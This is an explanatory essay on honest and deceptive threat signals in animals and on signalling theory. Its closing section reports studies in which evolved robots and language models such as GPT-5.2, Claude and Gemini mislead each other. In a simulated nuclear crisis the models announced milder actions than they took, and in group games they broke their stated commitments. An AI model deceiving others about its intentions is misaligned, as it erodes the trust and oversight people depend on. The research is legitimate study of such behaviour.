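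Laidre and Sandra Vehrencamp proposed that a vulnerability cost keeps soft song honest. A listener can hear soft song only from nearby, usually within 10 to 20 metres, so singing softly might reveal that a male is within reach. Searcy, Anderson and Nowicki (2008), in *Is bird song a reliable signal of aggressive intent?*, doubted this. Sound weakens with distance, so a song that sounds quiet to the listener may be a soft song from nearby or a loud one from farther away. A song that arrives loud is better evidence that the singer is close.

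Searcy and colleagues suggested instead that soft song has a "competing functions" cost: a male that sings softly at one rival gives up the chance to warn off his neighbours, who cannot hear him. To test this, Searcy and Nowicki temporarily removed males from their territories and simulated a singing contest with two loudspeakers, one playing an intruder's song at normal volume and the other playing the owner's song at normal or low volume. *Bird Song and the Problem of Honest Communication* (American Scientist, 2008) reports that other males intruded more often, and more seriously, when the owner's song was soft.

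This is direct evidence that soft song has a drawback. It is less clear whether the drawback keeps the signal honest, because neighbours can't hear the singer whether he is ready to attack or bluffing. In the mantis shrimp model, a penalty that was the same for every animal that threatened could not separate the strong from the rest. Searcy and Nowicki answer that soft song shows the singer is giving all his attention to one rival. That would make bluffing less attractive to a male with other intruders to worry about, but a bluffer whose neighbours cause little trouble would lose little.

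### Birds that threaten too much or too little

Some song sparrows sing many soft songs but behave mildly (over-signallers), while others are aggressive but sing few (under-signallers). Ball (2013) reports that Michael Beecher and colleagues found the tendency to over- or under-signal to be a stable trait of individual birds, which they call "communicativeness". Over-signallers may be bluffers. Under-signallers are harder to explain, because a bird that attacks without warning gives up the chance to win without a fight.

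Male song sparrows seem to benefit when their signals don't match their aggression. Akçay (2015), in *The fitness consequences of honesty*, measured each male's aggression by how often he flew around and how close he came during a simulated intrusion, and his signalling by how many soft songs he sang. Among the less aggressive males, those that sang more soft songs survived longer on their territories, while among the more aggressive males, those that sang fewer survived longer.

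The result for mild males is what we would expect if bluffing works. It comes closer than the experiments with stuffed rivals to showing that false threats benefit the birds that make them. But it is a correlation, so it does not show that these males survived because rivals believed them. Mild males that sing a lot might instead survive because they are healthier.

If soft song provokes a rival to strike first, an aggressive male may do better to attack without warning. He avoids the retaliation that Templeton and colleagues found, and he may also catch his rival unprepared. He resembles a Trojan sparrow, since he is more dangerous than his signals suggest. Akçay notes that most departures from reliable signalling in song sparrows are of this kind. The standard theory instead predicts too many threats.

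If males with mismatched signals survive longer, they should become more common, and soft song should eventually stop predicting attack. Akçay describes this as an unsolved puzzle. Számadó offers a partial answer from his simulations. In one stable mixture, honest animals, both strong and weak, coexist with weak animals that pretend to be strong and strong animals that pretend to be weak. He compares the two kinds of pretender to over-signallers and under-signallers.

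The comparison does not fully fit the survival data. Strategies in a stable mixture must do equally well on average, so males with mismatched signals, which survive better, would have to do worse in some other way, perhaps by having fewer mates or raising fewer young. Researchers would need to measure lifetime reproduction to test this.

### Mandrills and the memory of past threats

Animals that meet repeatedly can also learn whose threats to believe. Maynard Smith told Web of Stories that people do not lie all the time because a listener who remembers the last lie won't believe the next statement.

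If rivals remember exposed bluffs, bluffing is not worthwhile for an animal that expects to meet them often enough. Suppose that 60% of an animal's bluffs succeed and each success is worth 10, so a bluff gains 6 on average. The other 40% are exposed, and each exposure lowers the animal's payoff by 3 in every later meeting because rivals ignore its true threats. A bluff therefore loses an average of 1.2 per later meeting, and is worthwhile only if the animal expects fewer than five such meetings. This assumes that a rival's past behaviour is a good guide to its future behaviour. A mantis shrimp's weakness lasts only days, but a tendency to back up threats might last much longer, as communicativeness seems to in song sparrows.

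Laidre (2005), in *Honest signaling of intentions*, compared memory and vulnerability as explanations for honest threats in mandrills, large African monkeys that live in stable groups. He judged dominance by which animal moved away when another approached, then recorded what happened after each threat.

Other mandrills generally ignored threats from subordinates. Subordinates responded to fewer than half of dominants' threats in the way the dominant presumably wanted. When they did not, the dominant was significantly more likely to direct further aggression at them. Laidre concludes that dominants were honestly committed to the conflict, and that the results fit the idea that mandrills remember past encounters.

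The observations do not directly show that mandrills remember bluffs. Mandrills could ignore a subordinate's threat because they can see that the subordinate is smaller, without remembering whether it has bluffed. Dominants may also have carried out their threats because they were strong enough to do so safely, in which case their threats revealed fighting ability as well as resolve. A stronger test would compare responses to two animals of similar rank, only one of which had recently failed to carry out a threat.

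Laidre found almost no retaliation against threats, which he counts as evidence against the vulnerability explanation. But riskier threats worked better, and mandrills were less likely to direct the riskiest ones at more dominant animals. These two findings partly support the explanation.

The lack of retaliation is weaker evidence than it seems, because subordinates may avoid the threats that would provoke a dominant to attack. The danger could then keep threats honest without an observer ever seeing an attack. To find out whether the danger is real, researchers would need to get subordinates to make threats they normally avoid, much as Tibbetts and Izzo gave wasps false faces. Laidre suggests that vulnerability could still matter between mandrills that do not know each other because one has just joined the group, or when a dominance relationship is being reversed.

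## What keeps most threats honest

Biologists have proposed a different safeguard against bluffing for almost every species. A stag cannot pull his larynx lower than his breastbone, wasps attack a rival whose face does not match its behaviour, and a song sparrow that sings softly may provoke the listener to strike. The evidence for these safeguards is very uneven:

| Signal | What a bluff overstates | What faking costs or requires | Who tests it | How common bluffing is | Strength of the evidence |
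|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls of red and fallow deer | Body size or stamina | The breastbone limits how far the larynx descends, and extra roars are tiring | Rivals that roar back, walk alongside or fight | All males stretch the vocal tract, so this misleads nobody | Good for size, weaker for how rivals use the calls |
| Calls of green frogs | Body size | Possibly an attack by a larger rival | Rivals that approach anyway | Small males often lower their pitch, but nobody knows how often this works | Good that pitch drops, weak that it deceives |
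| Regrown claws of fiddler crabs | Strength of the pinch | Losing a better claw first, then losing more fights | Any male that wants the burrow | 7% of males near Darwin, up to 44% in *U. annulipes* | Strong |
| Claws of slender crayfish | Strength of the pinch | Slower escape, and defeat if the rival fights | Rivals that do not back away | Not counted, but claw size explains only about half the variation in males' strength | Moderate |
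| Claws of snapping shrimp | Body size | Possibly a long fight with a larger rival | Larger rivals | Not counted | Moderate |
| Meral spread of mantis shrimp | Ability to fight at all | Greater exposure if the intruder attacks | Intruders that attack | Most newly moulted residents display, so perhaps 18% to 32% of displays on a reef are bluffs | Strong for the bluff, weak for what limits it |
| Faces of paper wasps | Fighting ability | More aggression from rivals | Rivals in long contests | Unknown in nature | Strong for rivals' reactions, weak for natural faces |
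| Bibs of house sparrows | Rank | Possibly attacks by males with large bibs | Other males in the flock | Unknown | Weak |
| Soft song of song sparrows | Willingness to attack | Possibly an attack by the listener | The rival that hears it | Unknown | Good that it predicts attack, weak for what deters bluffing |

Researchers have come close to counting bluffers only in fiddler crabs and mantis shrimp. A crab has to lose a claw before it can bluff, and a mantis shrimp has to moult. The animals do not choose these events, which limits how many can bluff. Dawkins and Guilford pointed out that the duration of moulting, not testing by opponents, limits how many mantis shrimp bluff. The two best-documented bluffs are therefore poor evidence that sceptical opponents keep bluffing rare, but more useful evidence of how much bluffing opponents will tolerate.

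### The break-even share of bluffs

To generalise the earlier calculation with the Hawk-Dove values, suppose that an animal loses *L* if it challenges a real threat, gains *G* if it challenges a bluff, and gets nothing if it yields. When a share *b* of threats are bluffs, challenging is worth *bG* − (1 − *b*)*L* on average. The animal should yield as long as this is negative, which is when *b* is below

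*L*/(*L* + *G*)

Only the ratio of *L* to *G* matters:

| Loss from challenging a real threat | Break-even share of bluffs |
|---|---|
| *G*/9 | 10% |
| *G* | 50% |
| 9*G* | 90% |

If a mistaken challenge does nine times as much harm as a successful one does good, animals should keep yielding even when most threats are false. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of tufted capuchin monkeys, makes the same argument about alarms. If a monkey loses food worth 1 by fleeing from a false alarm, and an average of 99 by ignoring a true one, it should flee until 99% of alarms are false. Biologists often remark that dishonest signals can be stable if they are infrequent, as *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* does in a discussion of plants that warn each other of attack, but by this reasoning they can also be stable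 when they are frequent.

The fiddler crabs provide a rough test. Male *U. annulipes* did not single out rivals with regrown claws, even though as many as 44% of males had them. If every regrown claw is a bluff and every original claw is a real threat, yielding to a long claw is worthwhile only if the loss from challenging a strong rival (*L*) is at least 0.44/0.56, or about 79%, of the gain from evicting a weak one (*G*).

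However, males with regrown claws do not always lose. In the Japanese population, they won 15 of their 36 decided fights against males with original claws. Suppose a burrow is worth 10. If males with regrown claws always lost, a challenger would do better to yield once the harm from losing a fight exceeded 7.9. If he beat them only 70% of the time, yielding would be better once the harm exceeded 4.5, because he could also lose to a bluffer. Males with original claws do not always win either, which raises the threshold again. The crabs therefore show that animals can tolerate a large share of weak claws, but the 0.79 does not measure how dangerous their fights are.

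The condition is stricter in the simplified example of the mantis shrimp model, where the weakest 25% of residents and the strongest 12% threaten, so about 68% of threats are bluffs. An intruder of middling strength that attacks a bluffer wins a cavity worth 10 but loses 2 in the fight, for a net gain of 8. Fleeing is as good as attacking only if the intruder loses about 16.7 when it challenges a strong resident, which is far more than the cavity is worth. A mantis shrimp's blow could do this much harm, but blows between hard-shelled animals usually land on the armoured telson and rarely injure.

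The example also assumed that intruders weaker than 0.6 flee from threats and stronger ones attack. Yet every intruder with a strength between 0.25 and 0.88 would beat the same bluffers and lose to the same strong residents. They should respond differently only if losing harms the stronger intruders less. It does in the published model, where the harm from a fight increases steadily with an animal's weakness, according to its creators' article in American Scientist. The loss of 16.7 would then apply to an intruder of strength 0.6.

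The real share of bluffs may be much lower than 68%. If a third of displays on a reef are bluffs, as the rough estimate from the arena experiment suggests, *L* needs to be only about half of *G* for an intruder to benefit from heeding the display. It would then benefit even if strong residents seldom injured it seriously.

The break-even share also depends on what an animal can get elsewhere. Suppose *L* and *G* are both 10, so the break-even share is 50%. Now suppose an animal that yields can find something worth 2 nearby, but an animal that loses a fight cannot. Compared with yielding, it then loses 12 by challenging a real threat and gains only 8 by exposing a bluff, so the break-even share rises to 60%. This fits Sievert Rohwer's observation, which Dawkins and Guilford discuss, that birds were more likely to respect badges of status when food was scattered than when it was clumped. A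 bird that gives up a scattered seed can look for another, but a clump may be worth fighting over.

### The price of finding out

The effort and risk of checking a threat also affect how much bluffing an animal should accept. Dawkins and Guilford argued that earlier theories left out this effort and risk and included only the demands on the signaller.

Assessing a rival can take effort and time. A red deer stag holding a harem roars slowly at the start of an encounter, which reveals little about his stamina. To make him roar at his full rate, a challenger has to roar hard himself, and both may end up exhausted. The size of a rival's antlers, by contrast, takes almost no effort to judge. Many other displays are revealing because they last a long time, so a rival has to watch for a long time, often where predators can find it.

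Dawkins and Guilford made their argument in words, but it is easy to put into numbers. Let *A* be what an animal loses by checking whether a threat is real. After checking, it challenges bluffers and yields to the rest, so checking is worth *bG* − *A* on average. This is better than yielding if *b* is above *A*/*G*, and better than challenging without checking if *b* is below 1 − *A*/*L*. If *L* and *G* are both 10, the best responses are these:

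| Loss from checking, *A* | Yield if bluffs make up | Check if they make up | Challenge without checking if they make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 10% | 10% to 90% | more than 90% |
| 3 | less than 30% | 30% to 70% | more than 70% |
| 5 or more | less than 50% | never worthwhile | more than 50% |

When a signal is easy to check, an animal should therefore tolerate a smaller share of bluffs before it stops taking the signal on trust. This fits Bee's suggestion about why bullfrogs ignore pitch. When checking is very demanding, the animal has to gamble on whether the signal is honest, as if it could not check at all.

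Checking is also pointless if the animal already knows the answer. Dawkins and Guilford stress that a display carries information, in the technical sense, only if it reduces the receiver's uncertainty. Hens fight and display when they first meet and then remember who won, so they do not need to assess each other every day. Female red deer also give way to females that have beaten them before. Stags cannot rely on memory during the rut because a rival that was fresh last week may now be exhausted, so another roaring contest is worth the effort.

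Animals that meet too many strangers to remember them all can learn about types of rival instead. A bird that keeps losing to birds with dark bibs can avoid any bird that has one. This takes much less effort than assessing each rival, but it lets a weak bird with a dark bib benefit from other birds' victories. Dawkins and Guilford expected such shortcuts to replace most honest but demanding signals, making dishonest signals widespread.

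The conclusion is too broad for some of the signals in the comparison table. A low-pitched or low-formant call takes little effort to hear, so listeners save little by switching to a less reliable signal. The argument works best where a reliable assessment requires a long display or a dangerous approach. Even there, it predicts that some animals will cheat, but not how many.

### Bluffers and doubters

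The break-even formula describes only one side of the contest. Weak animals must also gain by bluffing, which depends on how often their opponents challenge them. More weak animals should bluff if opponents always yield, and bluffing should disappear if opponents always challenge. In one possible outcome, which game theorists call a hybrid equilibrium, strong animals always give the signal, weak ones sometimes do, and receivers sometimes disbelieve it.

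*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes such an equilibrium in courtship. A female gains 2 by mating with a high-quality male, 0 by mating with a low-quality one and 1 by refusing. High-quality males always send the signal, and low-quality males sometimes copy it. The female is indifferent between accepting and refusing a male that signals when half of the males that signal are of low quality, so she can do no better by always trusting the signal or by always ignoring it.

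In a contest game with a hybrid equilibrium, harsher treatment of exposed bluffers leads to fewer challenges but does not reduce the share of threats that are bluffs. Suppose a weak animal gains *V* if its rival believes its bluff, loses *H* if the rival challenges it, and gets nothing if it does not threaten. Bluffing is as good as keeping quiet when rivals challenge a share *V*/(*V* + *H*) of threats. If *V* and *H* are both 10, rivals must challenge half of all threats, but if *H* rises to 40, they need to challenge only 20%. The share of threats that are bluffs stays at *L*/(*L* + *G*) because that share keeps rivals undecided about whether to challenge.

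Greater harm to bluffers can reduce their numbers when animals attack for reasons other than catching bluffs, because the attacks continue as bluffers become rarer, but it may not do so if rivals challenge only as often as the share of bluffs makes worthwhile. In Enquist's game of badges, strong animals attack every rival that wears the strong badge, whether or not any are bluffing. Intruding fiddler crabs have to challenge somebody because they need a burrow. Routine fighting may therefore control bluffing better than deliberate tests of suspicious threats.

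All these calculations involve a single receiver, but many threats reach several animals at once. *Why Animals Lie* (Rowell, Ellner and Reeve, 2006) presents a model in which signallers deceive at a substantial rate and receivers still partly believe the signal. The New York Times reported that the model has two receivers, each of which can treat a signal as honest or dishonest. A signaller may benefit from being honest with one receiver, but the other could use the same honest signal against it.

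The break-even formula suggests one reason a second listener could matter. Suppose 30% of an animal's threats are bluffs. A rival with a break-even share of 20% should ignore the threats, but a smaller rival that would suffer more in a fight might have a break-even share of 60% and should still retreat. The bluffs could then persist even though the first rival ignores them.

### Starting from honesty or from noise

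A mixture of honest and false signals can be stable without being likely to evolve. Számadó examined this in his 2017 simulations of Enquist's game. Each simulated animal had one gene that determined whether it was weak or strong, three that governed its signal and responses if it was weak, and three that governed them if it was strong. The animals could evolve 36 different ways of behaving.

He ran 3,000 combinations of prize value and harm from fighting, ten times each. These came from a range in which he and a colleague had earlier found signalling. He also tested the 12 combinations used by the group that had found no mixtures of honest animals and cheats. Some populations began with a random mix of all 36 strategies, and others with only eight, including honest ones.

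Within the first range, signalling evolved readily from the eight strategies but usually not from a random start. With the other group's 12 combinations, signalling hardly ever evolved from either starting point. Honest signals failed there along with false ones, so that group's result is not evidence that honesty drives out bluffing.

The values in one of that group's two models help explain this. The prize was worth 100, a fight between equals did 15 units of harm, and a weak animal that lost to a strong one suffered 50 or 70. Under the rule given earlier for Enquist's game, if half the animals are strong, honesty is stable only when losing to a stronger rival does at least 50 units more harm (half the prize's value) than fighting an equal. The difference was 35 in one case and 55 in the other, so honest signalling was unstable in the first and only just stable in the second.

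Számadó defends the restricted starting population by arguing that signals probably begin as cues that already reveal something, such as the opening movements of an attack, and do not evolve from random behaviour. This is reasonable, but it means his simulations are better at explaining how honest and false signals can last than how signalling starts. Noble (1998), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems*, simulated alarm calls, contests and courtship, and found that reliable communication evolved in a "surprisingly narrow range of circumstances". He acknowledged a serious gap between his models and what biologists observe in animals.

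### The handicap principle

The break-even share limits how many bluffs receivers should tolerate, but it does not explain why a weak animal would refrain from bluffing while receivers still believe threats. For many years the most popular explanation was the handicap principle. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden, and that a male shows his quality by surviving with it. He later extended the idea to all signals, writing with a co-author that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". He also thought signals had to be wasteful, because only an animal with plenty to spare has resources to waste.

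A gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air several times before it runs. Zahavi argued that the leaps show the predator that the gazelle is too fit to be worth chasing. A weak gazelle that leapt as high would use up the strength it needed to escape.

Many biologists rejected the idea until Alan Grafen published a mathematical version in 1990. In his main example, a male's fitness is

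*p*^*r* × *q*^*a*

where *q* is his true quality, between 0 and 1, and *a* is the strength of his signal. The quality that females infer from the signal is *p*, and *r* determines how much a better impression increases his mating success. The second part of the formula is his chance of survival. Each additional unit of signal multiplies that chance by *q*, so it halves the survival of a male with a quality of 0.5 but leaves a male with a quality of 0.7 with 70% of his.

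Suppose one more unit of signal would increase either male's mating success by 60%. The weaker male's fitness would be multiplied by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so he would lose by signalling more. The stronger male's would be multiplied by 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12, so he would gain. The two males do best at different levels of signal, and females can infer a male's quality from the level he chooses.

Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, and that any character that signals quality "must be a handicap". Most textbooks adopted this view. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misinterpreted his own model. The males in the model waste nothing, because each produces the signal that gives him the best combination of survival and mating success. In their view, the model instead supports Zahavi's 1977 idea that males adjust their signals to what their condition allows them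 to bear.

### What a cheat would lose

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, take this criticism further. They argue that what an honest animal pays for its signal does not keep the signal honest. Honesty depends on what a weak animal would gain and lose by switching to the signal of a strong one. Four invented signals show the difference. Being taken for strong is worth 10 to any animal, and a negative price means that the signal itself brings a benefit:

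| Price for a strong animal | Price for a weak animal | Net gain for a strong animal | Net gain for a weak animal | Who gives the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Both |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | −2 | Only the strong |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | −2 | Only the strong |
| −2 | 12 | 12 | −2 | Only the strong |

Strong and weak animals both lose something by giving the signal in the top row, but both still gain overall, so the signal doesn't indicate strength. The other three signals are equally honest, although a strong animal's loss from signalling is 4 for one and zero for another, and the third benefits it. That loss matters only if it becomes so large that strong animals stop signalling too.

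Számadó and colleagues prefer to explain honesty by trade-offs, in which an animal cannot increase one thing without reducing another. In Grafen's model, the trade-off is between mating success and survival. Számadó and colleagues object to the phrase "costly signalling" because it leaves out the signal's benefits. A weak animal might still use a false signal that put it in great danger if the benefit outweighed the danger. The broken-wing display, for instance, draws a predator towards the bird that performs it, but is evidently worth the risk.

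In 2022 Számadó and other colleagues tested the idea with people in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*. They randomly assigned each signaller a high or low quality. The signaller then sent a strong or weak signal to request a resource, which another player could grant or refuse. The researchers varied whether the strong signal was costly, free or profitable for high-quality players. They also varied whether switching from the weak signal to the strong one had no drawback, the same drawback for everyone, or a greater drawback for low-quality players. They tested all nine combinations.

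Players signalled honestly when the drawback was greater for low-quality players, whether the signal was costly, free or profitable for high-quality players. Costly signals without this difference were not honest. The experiment separates the effect of the cost itself from the effect of this difference, which is very hard to do with animals. But the researchers set the payoffs, so the result shows that people respond to such incentives, not which incentives animals face.

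The threats in the comparison table provide some of that evidence. Swimming tests on slender crayfish did not show that large claws burden weak males more than strong ones, so those claws may resemble the top row of invented signals. By contrast, a strong paper wasp's facial markings may burden it very little, while a weak wasp with the same markings provokes attacks.

In the simplified example of the mantis shrimp model, residents of strength 0.1 and 0.5 face the same average penalty for threatening, but only the weaker one gains enough to outweigh it. A biologist would therefore need to measure both the penalty and the gain to tell which residents benefit from threatening.

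Számadó and colleagues also believe that the rival explanations are special cases of their theory. Opponents' attacks, for instance, create a trade-off between gaining the prize and avoiding injury. The researchers are sceptical of indices because it is hard to tell whether an animal is unable to fake a signal or would merely lose by doing so, and a physical limit still needs an evolutionary explanation. For example, a larynx that could descend past the breastbone might interfere with a stag's breathing or swallowing, in which case a trade-off would explain why stags have not evolved one.

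The theory's broadest claim, that every honest signal between animals with conflicting interests involves a trade-off, is nearly true by definition. If a weak animal would gain by being taken for strong but still does better by not faking, then faking must have some disadvantage for it. No observation of a stable honest signal could contradict this. The claim is still useful because it leads researchers to look for the disadvantage of faking, but they cannot learn from it what that disadvantage is in any particular species.

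Számadó and colleagues make a riskier prediction, that dishonest signals reduce survival and reproduction as much as honest ones do. The regrown claws of two-toned fiddler crabs appear to contradict this, since original claws use 43% more oxygen than regrown ones. The theory could still be right, because oxygen use is not a direct measure of lost survival or offspring, and males with regrown claws also lose more fights. A fair test would compare how the two kinds of claw affect lifetime reproduction.

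They also predict that animals will cheat more when the usual trade-off disappears. An animal that is likely to die soon has little future to protect, so it may put everything into its signals even if it is in poor condition. Many, but not all, studies of courtship support this idea. Threats should also be less reliable when they come from an old or sick animal that will not survive to another breeding season, because it would lose less by provoking a fight.

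### The defence of costly signalling

Grafen himself has helped to revise the theory. In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) accept that animals can give honest signals with almost no loss of fitness. But they still place such signals within costly signalling theory, because the signals are honest for the same basic reason as a peacock's train: an animal that faked them would lose more fitness than it gained.

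Their model begins with a trait that reflects quality before females pay attention to it. For example, high-quality males might fly best with longer tails. If one male's quality is one unit higher than another's, his best tail length is β units longer. Any male flies worse if his tail is longer or shorter than his best length. If females begin to prefer longer tails, males gain by growing tails longer than is best for flight, but a low-quality male has to exceed his best length by more than a high-quality male does to reach the same tail length.

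In the model, the signal is honest whenever the slope, β, is positive, and the size of β determines how exaggerated the signal becomes. With the other values set to 1, the tails of the highest-quality males level off at 1/β units above the best length for flight. This excess approaches 2 units if β is 0.5 and half a unit if β is 2. When the slope is steep, a weak male would have to grow a tail very unsuited to him to pass as strong, so strong males can stand out with little exaggeration. They have to exaggerate much more when the slope is shallow, because faking is easy.

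Applied to contests, the model suggests that the disadvantages of producing a badge of status are unlikely to explain such badges on their own. The best bib size for purposes other than signalling presumably depends little on a sparrow's strength, so β should be close to zero. The model would then predict extravagant bibs, which sparrows do not have. Either attacks by opponents also make large bibs disadvantageous, or badges are not very honest. The evidence on house sparrows does not rule out either possibility.

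Experiments with animals also support some role for costs. *Maynard Smith revisited* cites a study of blue jays in which signals stayed honest only when they were costly. Számadó and Penn reply that costs stabilised honesty in that experiment only when the birds' interests conflicted, and that signals were honest without any cost when their interests coincided. The cost was having to make shuttle flights that the receivers could not see, so the waste cannot have impressed them. The experiment therefore supports the view that costs can deter false signals, but not Zahavi's stronger claims.

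The peacock's train is a less decisive counterexample than critics suggest. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* points out that males with longer trains take off faster. But Számadó and colleagues themselves explain that such correlations can hide a trade-off. Money spent on a house can't be spent on a car, yet people with expensive houses often have expensive cars because rich people can spend more on both. Likewise, a strong male might grow a long train and still fly well despite the burden.

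The two sides now agree on the main point about threats, which is that an honest animal need not lose anything by signalling, but a weak animal must lose more than it gains by copying the signal. Számadó and colleagues insist that their disagreement with costly signalling is more than a matter of words, and the choice of words has affected what biologists measure. Researchers spent decades recording how much energy honest animals use to signal. Experiments that make a weak animal signal falsely, such as by painting a wasp's face, are more informative because they show what it would lose and gain by cheating.

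### Are threats mostly honest?

By Searcy and Nowicki's standard, nearly every lasting signal is honest, because receivers should stop heeding a signal that does not benefit them on average. But if *L* is nine times *G*, a threat can meet this standard even when 85% of the animals making it are bluffing. Dawkins and Guilford thought that calling such a signal honest would trivialise the word.

Számadó and colleagues write that signals need not be honest "even on average" to persist. This is compatible with Searcy and Nowicki's claim if the two concern different averages. Even if most threats are false, animals can still do better on average by heeding threats than by ignoring them. Saying that most threats are honest is therefore informative only if it means that most threats are true, which the argument from stability does not establish.

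Grafen's mathematical model and many that followed it show that honest threats are possible by identifying conditions under which an honest population is stable. But *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* notes that finding one honest equilibrium does not rule out others in which some animals cheat, or show that a real population would reach the honest one.

Observers of contests are likely to miss bluffs. A successful bluff ends the contest, so the rival never exposes it. Bluffers may also choose opponents that are unlikely to test them, as soft mantis shrimp do when they display more at small intruders. Suppose that 40 of 100 threats are bluffs, but rivals challenge only 5% of the bluffs and 10% of the real threats. An observer would see rivals challenge two bluffs and six real threats, and would conclude that only 25% of threats were bluffs. If rivals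 could spot suspicious threats and challenged those more often, the observer would overestimate the share of bluffs.

The best-known bluffs, such as regrown claws, are ones that biologists can recognise without watching a contest. Other bluffs about strength or resolve may leave no such trace. Dawkins and Guilford noted a similar pattern in birds that lay eggs in the nests of other members of their species, a deception so effective that biologists had only recently realised how common it was.

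Penn and Számadó, however, write that many studies refute the assumption that signals are usually honest. They cite, among others, the regrown claws of *U. annulipes* and a cuttlefish whose males show courtship colours to a female on one side of the body and female colours to a rival on the other. These examples refute the claim that signals are always honest, but they cannot show what is usual, since biologists chose to study and report them because the animals were deceiving each other. That selection makes deception seem too common. Bluffs that are hard to detect have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

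The evidence that threats are honest is better for some kinds of threat than for others. In deer, the link between the formants of a call and the caller's body size has been observed, and it doesn't depend on any theory of honest signals. Deer calls can fairly be described as mostly honest. That description fits house sparrows' bibs poorly, because the bibs are barely related to rank.

A survey of fiddler crabs near Darwin found that more than nine in ten males had an original claw. This comes closest to the kind of count that could show how common honest threats are, because it included males whether or not they had been in a contest. No comparable count exists for threats about resolve.

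## What the animal evidence predicts for populations of AI agents

Nobody can tell whether an animal that frightened off its rival would have gone on to attack. Researchers can avoid this problem with artificial agents by recording both what an agent announces and what it then does. They have experimented on simulated robots that evolve and, more recently, on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In both cases, the agents mislead each other, but not always for the same reasons as animals.

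### Robots that evolved to mislead

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated robots that looked for food in a square arena three metres wide. Food and poison both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. It gained points for time spent at the food and lost them for time at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, which took no energy. But a robot that drew others to the food faced more competition, because only eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once.

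Each population had 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations. Artificial genes determined how a robot responded to what it sensed, and successful robots passed their genes, with random mutations, to the next generation. The researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether they selected the best individuals or the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

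Deception evolved only when the robots were unrelated and the researchers selected individuals. These robots tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations other robots moved towards blue light. Their colonies collected less food than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. In the other three combinations of relatedness and selection, the robots lit up mainly near the food or mainly near the poison, others responded appropriately, and the colonies did better than those with disabled lights.

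Floreano and colleagues suggest that the false signal exploited an older, accurate one. The first robots flashed at random but gathered at the food, so there was more blue light there. Robots therefore evolved to approach blue light, which made it useful to flash away from the food. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, so the deception might not have lasted indefinitely.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller's follow-up, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (2009), found that unrelated robots evolved to hide the food's location, but never completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never emitted blue light near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. As robots gave away less, others responded less to blue light. Lighting up near food then attracted fewer competitors, so selection against it weakened.

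This is another reason honest and misleading signals can coexist, besides the effort and risk of checking them. However, the lights were not threats, and the robots could not injure each other. The experiments mainly show that deception can evolve in very simple agents, and that it depends on whose success selection rewards.

### What language models threaten and what they do

Some work on AI already uses the biologists' approach to deception. *AI Deception* (2025) describes a functional definition that comes from animal signalling theory. Like Searcy and Nowicki's definition, it does not depend on what the signaller knows or intends.

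In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied threats directly by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each player announced an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could differ. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored their severity on a scale that the players did not see, with 450 for the first use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

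Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. But many of the mismatches were not bluffs. When Claude took a severe action, it had usually announced something milder:

| Severity of Claude's action | As announced | Less than announced | More than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
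| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude therefore resembled the aggressive song sparrows that sing few soft songs. Its signals could mislead a rival, but by understating its resolve.

These figures group turns by what Claude did, so they do not show how often Claude's severe threats were empty. If Claude threatened a nuclear strike and then did almost nothing, the turn would count as a low-severity action. Finding the share of bluffs among severe threats would require grouping the turns by what Claude announced.

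The models rarely gave way. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and demonstrations as well as strikes. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Bluffing is useful only if rivals sometimes retreat, as slender crayfish often do, so these models gave each other little reason to bluff.

Being believed did not always help either. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did, and it lost all four games against the other models. We would expect this from Maynard Smith's 1974 argument that a rival can take advantage of an animal that truthfully reveals how soon it will give up.

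GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. On the next-to-last turn of one game, it announced a step that scored 350 but took one that scored 80. On the last turn it chose a nuclear campaign that scored 725, which the simulation's rule for random accidents raised to 1,000. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced. Discounting a genuine threat can be disastrous, whereas Hurd's shopkeepers lose little when they discount a genuine $20 bill.

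### Promises, and agents that believe them

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, also recorded what agents planned before they made an announcement. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of one of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then acted. They all saw the results and took notes on each other's trustworthiness into the next round. When all five agents used the same model, the share of announcements they broke depended heavily on the game:

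| Model | Lowest share of announcements broken | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

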